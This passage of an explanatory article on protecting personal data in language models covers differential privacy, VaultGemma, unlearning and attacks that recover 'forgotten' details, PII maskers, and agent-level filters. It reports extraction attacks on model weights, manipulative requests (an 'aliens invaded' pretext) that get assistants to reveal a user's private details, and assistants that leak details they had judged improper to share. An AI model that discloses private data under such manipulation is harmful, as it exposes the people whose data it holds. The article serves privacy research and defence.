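| VaultGemma 1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0% |

Clipping delayed leakage in two models, hardly affected it in a third and increased it in the fourth at 50 occurrences. It barely reduced accuracy. When noise was added as well, none of the 9,600 attempts succeeded, and ten random samples per detail recovered nothing either. But the models got much worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a test on which guessing scores about 33%. Compared with clipping alone, accuracy fell from 86% to 74% for Gemma 2, from 81% to 47% for Llama and from 64% to 32% for VaultGemma.

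### When many records contain the same detail

The guarantee weakens quickly when a detail occurs in several records. Removing one record changes a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing k of them can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). At ε = 2, five records raise the limit on the probability of Ruth's phone number from one in a million to 2.2%. With seven, the factor is 1.2 million, which would put the limit above 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the probability at all. Noor and colleagues' models still revealed nothing after 50 occurrences, but the guarantee didn't ensure that result, and a stronger attack might have extracted something.

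Lukas and colleagues explain the problem as a difference between who supplied a text and whom it is about. If six coworkers mention Ruth's diagnosis in their own messages, differential privacy helps conceal that any one of them wrote about it, but the model may still learn the diagnosis. In the researchers' experiments, details that occurred once never leaked from models trained with differential privacy, but some repeated details did.

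The insurer can partly solve this by treating all of a customer's chats as one record, which is called user-level privacy. The ten chats about Ruth's refund would then be protected together. But a chat in which her husband mentions her illness would still belong to his record. To cover such chats too, the insurer would have to know everyone who might mention her, and protecting a large group takes so much noise that the model learns little.

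### VaultGemma

Developers have mostly used differential privacy in fine-tuning, where it does not protect details the model already memorised in pre-training. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model released in September 2025, was then the largest open model to use it throughout pre-training. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (about one in nine billion). Each training step used about 518,000 records, because a larger batch makes the added noise smaller relative to what the records have in common.

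A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. In the announcement, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can learn one that occurs in many. The training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. If the mix included the charity's page seven times, the guarantee would not usefully limit what the model could learn about Ruth.

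The researchers gave VaultGemma 50-token passages from about a million training texts, and it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorised some. But VaultGemma is much less capable than the similarly sized Gemma 3. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 and 6% for GPT-2. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, it scored 39%, below even GPT-2's 48%. Google describes private models as roughly five years behind ordinary ones. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at scale, alongside methods for fine-tuning Gemma models privately on companies' own data.

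Private pre-training doesn't protect the fine-tuning data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way, it reproduced almost half of the most repeated details, as their table shows. An insurer that started from VaultGemma would also need to add noise during its own training.

Noise can also make a model generate more false statements, and perplexity may not show this. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. The figure for GPT-2 XL was 39.1%, although Wikipedia's articles on those topics did not exist when OpenAI trained it. In fine-tuned models, the researchers found that noise spread the probability over more possible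 next tokens, which makes wrong tokens more likely.

They then trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that occurred 60 times per pass. Noise does more damage when the dataset is small, as this one was, but an insurer's few thousand chats are also a small dataset. A private model trained on them might protect Ruth's account number but still make up the rules of her policy.

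### Noise only where it is needed

Most of a support chat is harmless, so adding noise to all of it makes the model less accurate than it needs to be. Lukas and colleagues mention selective differential privacy, a proposal by Shi and colleagues to apply the protection only to text that contains sensitive information. In Ruth's chat, the model could train normally on the assistant's greeting and its explanation of how refunds work, and clipping and noise would apply only to the sentence with her account number.

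Ordinary differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in a whole record, whereas selective differential privacy compares two that differ only in the sensitive parts. The model can then learn freely from the rest, which should make it more accurate for the same ε. However, the developer again needs a program that finds the personal details. If the program fails to mark "I've been on lithium since March", that sentence gets no protection, just as it would stay in a scrubbed text. Marking too much does less harm, because the model still trains on the marked text and may learn something from it.

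### Editing the circuits that carry names

If a model has already memorised personal details, a developer can look for the parts that reproduce them. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small models on human rights cases and searched for the circuits that help produce names, locations and race. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them. For each type of detail, the researchers took 1,000 passages and made a copy of each with that detail changed, such as "Heidi Smith" for "John Smith". They scored every connection by how much it contributed to predicting the correct detail. Then they selected the highest-scoring connections shared by all three types and either switched them off or fixed them at their average values.

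In the medium-sized GPT-2, the edit reduced the share of training details an attacker could recover to 1.2%, from 8.5%, while perplexity rose only from about 9 to 10. Combining the edit with differential privacy training brought the share below 1% in every model tested. But with this combination, about 80% of the few details an attacker could still extract from the large GPT-2 were real, so the attacker could trust them more.

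The attack started from empty prompts, so it doesn't show what an attacker who already had half of Ruth's chat could recover. The edit weakens the model's ability to produce several types of memorised details for everyone in the data, so it isn't a way to remove just one person. It might also affect names that the model ought to write.

### Unlearning, and whether the detail is gone

Ruth may have a right under the GDPR to have her data erased. Unlearning methods are meant to change the trained model into the one that training without her data would have produced, but without repeating the training. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that some of these methods leave the weights unchanged. One kind adds instructions to the prompt. Another trains a helper model on the data to be forgotten and subtracts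 its predictions from those of the original. Either may be enough to keep her data from customers who see only the insurer's chat window, but anyone who has the weights can run the original model without the extra step.

Other methods do change the weights. A common one, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the data to be forgotten. It often includes a second term that keeps the model's other answers stable. To test five such methods, Hu and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise these details and then to forget some of them.

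After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about forgotten postcodes with nonsense. But the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by considering only letters and digits and picking the least likely one at each step. Suppose the next digit of Ruth's account number is 4. Unlearning might push its probability from 99% to almost zero, while the other nine digits get about 11% each. The model no longer writes the 4, but the digit's unusually low probability reveals it. Similarly, a number missing from a long random list revealed a secret in the tests on Claude and GPT-5.4.

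The 97% is the best result, and the attack requires the model's internal scores, but it shows that a model can fail every direct question while its weights still encode the answer. *PrivUn* (2026) tests models after unlearning with direct questions, examples in the prompt and further fine-tuning. Most unlearning methods left traces of the details spread across the model's layers, and fine-tuning easily brought the details back.

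*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more durable method. An attacker retrained the model on two of the five topics it had unlearned. Even after 1,000 steps, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. The topics were general facts, however, and the attack tests whether relearning one fact brings back another. To protect Ruth's account number, the method would also have to withstand a search through the least likely digits.

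Retraining without her data avoids this doubt. The insurer can afford to delete her chats and fine-tune the original model again, but the developer that used the charity's page in pre-training can rarely afford to retrain. Retraining can also expose someone else. When Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned again, the new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. Repeating the training without deleting anything revealed fewer new addresses, so chance alone did not explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses had probably been close to extractable before, since the first model already predicted them unusually well. It took four rounds of deletion before the same 25,000 prompts produced no more addresses. After erasing Ruth's chats, the insurer should therefore repeat its extraction tests for the customers who remain.

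## Filtering personal details around a deployed model

Ruth pasted her policy number into a chatbot's context this morning, so training methods cannot keep the number from that chatbot. The service can still limit where the number goes by placing filters around the model.

Suppose the chatbot belongs to a small advice company that pays a larger company to use its model. Ruth writes: "I'm Ruth Pellow, policy number 6620417385. My insurer won't pay for my psychiatric care because of my bipolar disorder. Can you draft an appeal?" Software could intervene at five points:

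| Point | Possible intervention | Who can still read the number |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's phone | Warn her, or mask the number before sending | Only Ruth |
| The advice company's server | Mask the number before the model receives the message | The advice company |
| Retrieval and memory | Fetch or save only what the task needs | Both companies, but only in this conversation |
| The reply, or an e-mail the assistant sends | Remove details the recipient should not get | Both companies |
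| Logs | Mask the number before storing the conversation | Both companies, while they handle the message |

### How Privacy Filter labels a message

Most of these interventions need a detector for personal details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a free detector small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser. It has 1.5 billion weights but uses only about 50 million per token, because each of its eight layers sends a token through only four of its 128 parallel groups of weights, called experts.

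OpenAI retrained a model that predicted the next token to label tokens instead. When the new model labels a token, it also uses the text after it, and each layer uses up to 128 tokens on either side. The model labels the whole text in one pass, which is much faster than writing out a masked copy.

The eight categories are names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins a detail, continues it, ends it or is the whole of it. One more label marks text that isn't personal, which makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels. The model gives each token a probability for every label.

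Picking the likeliest label for each token separately can go wrong. Suppose the model splits Ruth's policy number into three tokens and gives them these invented probabilities:

| Token | Begins an account number | Continues it | Ends it | Not personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 662 | 90% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 0417 | 2% | 44% | 2% | 52% |
| 385 | 1% | 4% | 90% | 5% |

The most likely label for the middle token is "not personal", which would leave 0417 in the text. But a detail that has begun must continue or end, so this sequence of labels is invalid. Privacy Filter uses Viterbi decoding to find the highest-scoring valid sequence. Here "begins, continues, ends" scores 0.90 × 0.44 × 0.90, or about 0.36, while labeling all three tokens "not personal" scores only 0.002, so the filter masks the whole number. Developers can adjust the scores for moving from one label to another so that the filter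 misses fewer personal details but masks more harmless text, or the reverse.

### What the benchmark score leaves out

In the model card, OpenAI reports Privacy Filter's scores on PII-Masking-300k, the Ai4Privacy corpus in which it found labelling mistakes, before and after correcting for missing labels:

| | Precision | Recall | F1, by token | F1, by complete detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
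| After correction | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 94.2% |

The "before" labels had already gone through an automatic clean-up. GPT-5.4 then reviewed details that the filter had found but that were not labelled in the corpus, and accepted about 10,000 of them as real. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with them all. They agreed with only 85% of its decisions about details the filter had apparently missed, so OpenAI did not change those labels. Precision therefore rose by almost three points, while recall hardly changed.

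The filter depends heavily on nearby clues. In a separate test, OpenAI gave it short English texts in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the detail, came after it or was missing. The filter found the following share of details:

| Type | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 79.7% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
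| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

Ruth's message is an easy case because "policy number" comes just before the digits. It would be harder if the chatbot asked for the number and she replied with only ten digits, so the advice company should run the filter on the whole conversation rather than on each message separately. Even then, the filter may miss a number if the clue is far away. When a text defined "marigold" as a stand-in for an account number and gave the number much later, recall fell as the distance grew. Spelling out digits as words or adding odd spaces also reduced recall, to between 63% and 67%.

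None of the eight categories covers illness, which is a bigger problem for Ruth. The filter would mask her name and policy number but leave "bipolar disorder" in place. A developer can add a category only by fine-tuning the model, which may not take much data. On the SPY corpus, which counts only the writer's own details as private, the filter's F1 rose from 54.5% to 96.2% after training on a tenth of the training set. But the test texts came from the same process as the training texts, so the gain on real messages would probably be smaller.

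The filter can also mask too much. In the sample e-mail OpenAI published with the release, it masks a product launch date and a project file number, neither of which obviously identifies a private person. The model card warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance. The card recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text. In one test, the filter's recall was 13 to 24 points lower in eleven other languages than in English.

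### Two maskers in a live chat

Test sentences are usually tidier than real messages. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* measured the difference by training two models, T5-small and Mistral 7B, on Ai4Privacy data and then using them in a bot on the chat service Discord. T5-small is tiny by current standards, and Mistral 7B is about a hundred times larger. Both write a masked copy of the message instead of labelling its tokens.

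| | T5-small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, test sentences | 88.9% | 96.2% |
| Recall, test sentences | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy, test sentences | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Accuracy, live messages | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| Average time per live message | 1.46 seconds | 15.6 seconds |

Slang and irregular grammar probably caused much of the drop in accuracy, and Mistral handled them better. The live figures are rough because the group of Discord users was small. Accuracy also counts ordinary words correctly left alone, so it does not measure how many personal details got through the filter.

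A masker that writes a new copy of a message can change its content, a risk that labelling avoids. One version of Mistral repeated text and added made-up content, producing 204,000 tokens where the correct output had 143,000, and its precision fell to 64.5%. The advice company could run T5 on Ruth's message before passing it on, but she would notice a 15-second delay. Mistral is better suited to cleaning stored conversations, where speed matters less.

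### Masking only what the question does not need

Even a perfect detector can spoil the answer. A chatbot that receives "My insurer won't pay for [TREATMENT] because of [CONDITION]" can draft only a generic appeal. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *PII-Bench*, measured this loss with invented descriptions of people, each paired with a question. To judge whether someone suits a research job, for example, a model needs the person's education and work history but not their phone number. GPT-4o answered questions about 200 descriptions with three levels of masking:

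| What the researchers masked | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 |
| All personal details | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Only details the question does not need | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Privacy is the share of details masked. Utility measures how well the answer compares with GPT-4o's answer to the unmasked text, so the first row scores 1.00 by definition. A utility of 0.52 doesn't mean half the answers were useless. The privacy score of 0.83 is close to the best that selective masking could achieve, because the benchmark's descriptions contain about 13 details on average and each question needs about two of them.

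Software first has to work out which two details are necessary, and models were much worse at this than people. For descriptions of one person, GPT-4o's best F1 at picking out the necessary details was 0.72, compared with 0.95 for human participants. The two small models reached at most 0.45. Their low scores are a problem because the small models would have to do the filtering. A cloud model can't decide what to hide from itself without first receiving everything.

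In *CAPID*, Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mask personal details that are irrelevant to a user's question. They had larger models write situations that mixed relevant and irrelevant details, and five annotators corrected the labels. In one example, a warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain, who lives in Springfield and has two children, asks how to feel less tired after long shifts. The filter should keep the job and the back pain but mask the town and the children.

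The researchers trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on 2,107 such examples and tested it on 150 Reddit posts. It judged relevance correctly for 80% of the details it found, compared with 69% for GPT-4.1 mini. But it found only 81% of the details, while GPT-4.1 mini found 91%. The Llama model would therefore let about a fifth of the details reach the cloud without judging their relevance.

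Two language models rated answers to selectively masked posts above answers to fully masked posts in about 80% of comparisons. Some advantage is expected because selective masking gives the answering model more information. But an earlier method of selective masking won only 48% to 58% of the same comparisons, so the training probably helped.

Filtering by relevance would protect Ruth's policy number but not her diagnosis. None of the 526 identifying codes in CAPID's data was necessary to answer a question, so a model trained on it would learn to mask her number. Software on her phone could keep the real number and put it back into the finished letter. But the details a question needs are often the ones people most want to protect. Ruth's diagnosis is the reason for the refusal, so the filter would correctly classify it as relevant and send it to the cloud.

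### A local model that writes the request

Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, tried to get the benefit of a cloud model without sending it the user's message. Their system has three steps:

1. A model on the user's own computer reads the message and writes a new request without the personal details. For Ruth, it might ask how to appeal when an insurer refuses to cover a psychiatric condition.
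2. The cloud model answers that request.
3. The local model combines the answer with Ruth's original message, adding her name, policy number and circumstances.

They tested it on 237 real requests from WildChat, with an eight-billion-weight Llama model on the user's side and GPT-4o mini in the cloud. Quality is the share of replies that a language model judged at least as good as the original ChatGPT reply in WildChat. Leakage is the average share of a request's personal details that the cloud model received.

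| Method | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with the original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini with personal details removed | 77.2% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama alone | 81.5% | 0% |

PAPILLON recovered most of the quality lost by removing the details. The last row makes this less impressive, because Llama alone gave better answers than GPT-4o mini did with redacted requests. Using the cloud improved quality over Llama alone by only four points, or about ten requests, and exposed some details. Even this gain is uncertain, because human raters agreed with the quality judge in only 65% to 71% of the cases they checked. Newer models would give different figures, but a developer should still check whether the local model is good enough on its own.

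Rewriting a request can also change what it asks for. In one case, the user wanted an e-mail rewritten, but the request sent to the cloud asked about cheap ways to travel. Li and colleagues counted only explicit details, such as names and companies, so their count might miss a diagnosis. They also tested requests one at a time, but several harmless requests from one account might identify Ruth when combined. A text cleaner such as Privasis's could do a simpler version of the first step.

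Another option is to warn Ruth and let her decide. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes the small models that Zeng and colleagues trained on labelled chatbot queries. They could one day run on people's devices, point out a private phrase before the user sends it, and explain what it reveals. Even the best one got about one message in eight wrong, so it would sometimes give a needless warning or miss a disclosure. People also might not act on the warnings. Ruth would probably send her diagnosis anyway, because she wants help with a dispute about it.

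Masking, rewriting and warnings on Ruth's phone don't affect details that other people supplied. If a recruiter asks the chatbot about her, the question contains only her name, so any diagnosis in the reply would come from the model's weights or a web search.

### Giving an assistant only what the task needs

Filters on Ruth's messages also don't protect details the service has already stored. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for assistants that deal with outsiders on a user's behalf. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to book a restaurant table. One language model, the minimiser, reads the task and her profile and selects what the booking needs, such as her name and phone number. A second model receives only those details and talks to the restaurant.

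The minimiser makes its choice before the restaurant has sent anything, so no message from the restaurant can influence that choice. If the restaurant has a good reason to ask for more details, the assistant has to ask Ruth.

To test the design, the researchers had outsiders invent reasons for needing private information. One message claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age. The results for Gemini Ultra were:

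| | Ordinary questions | Manipulative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Private details protected, ordinary assistant | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Private details protected, AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Appropriate details shared, ordinary assistant | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Appropriate details shared, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 87.3% |

Manipulation hardly affected AirGapAgent's protection, because the second model could not reveal details it had not been given. But the assistant also withheld about one in eight of the details it should have shared. The profiles were invented and contained only 26 clearly labelled items, which are easier to sort than the contents of a mailbox. Gemini Ultra also created the labels for what was appropriate to share, which favours it, although the researchers checked them. Under manipulation, protection was 87% with GPT-4, and 84% with Gemini Ultra on a harder set of open-ended questions.

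The design also needs a specific task. When the minimiser received only a general subject, such as "recommendations" instead of "recommend a movie for tonight", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. If Ruth says only "sort out my insurance", the minimiser might select far too much. Even with a clear task, an outsider can obtain anything the minimiser selects. For her appeal, the selection includes her diagnosis, which someone posing as the insurer could get.

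A service can also filter what it saves. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a loop in which disclosure leads to more disclosure in agents with long-term memory, and compares support agents with unfiltered memory, filtered memory or no memory.

### Checking what goes out

A filter on the reply is the first in this chain that can catch a detail the model memorised, such as another customer's account number. It can also catch details from the context. But a detector that looks only at the type of detail would mask the policy number in Ruth's own appeal, so the check also has to depend on who will receive the text.

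PrivacyChecker, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present in *Privacy in Action*, does this with instructions based on contextual integrity. Before it writes a message, the model lists each flow of information and describes it by the theory's five elements. It then writes "yes" or "no" for each flow with a short reason, and includes only what it has approved. On the 493 improper situations in PrivacyLens, the share of messages that leaked something changed as follows:

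| Model | Privacy instruction only | PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% |

Wang and colleagues report a reduction of more than 75% across models, which is about right for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but the reduction was 57% for o1 and 39% for the small Qwen model. With the checker, GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. A larger Qwen model leaked in 15.9% of messages when it wrote out its judgements, and in 30.6% when it made them without writing them out.

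The researchers found that in 18 of the 36 messages where DeepSeek-R1 still leaked, the model had wrongly approved the disclosure. In another 11, it had correctly rejected the disclosure but included the detail anyway. A separate program that removed rejected details from the draft might prevent many of those 11 leaks, but it wouldn't prevent the 18 that the model had approved.

Leaks were more common when an assistant used working e-mail and note-taking tools instead of a prepared record. In 150 such cases, OpenAI's o3 leaked 26.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% on prepared records. Some of its searches failed or returned private notes without the public material it needed. The researchers then tried the checker in the assistant's general instructions, in the description of the e-mail tool, and as a separate tool that had to approve every message. Leak rates fell to between 5.3% and 8.7%,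 a difference of only five messages, which is too small to clearly favor one position. In 36 more complex cases with three tools, the assistant still leaked 16.7% of the time with a version of the checker.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the checker by planting false information in the assistant's memory. A check for explicit details also can't catch a secret implied by the reply's wording or by the conspicuous absence of a number.

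### The copy in the logs

After Ruth closes the chat, the advice company may keep the conversation to investigate complaints or train a later model. Masking personal details in the stored copy limits the damage if someone leaves the files open to the internet, as happened at 302.ai, and keeps some of those details out of future training data. OpenAI recommends Privacy Filter for logs and training text, among other uses, and uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

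If a company's logs contain 200,000 personal details and the filter finds 98% of them, 4,000 remain in the masked logs. The company should therefore still restrict access to those logs and delete them when it no longer needs them.

It also can't mask copies held by others. The larger company may log the request it received, and an advertising tracker may have recorded the title of the web page. Masking on Ruth's phone would keep her policy number out of the log and the title, but either could still contain the words "bipolar disorder", because she had to mention her illness for the model to write the appeal.
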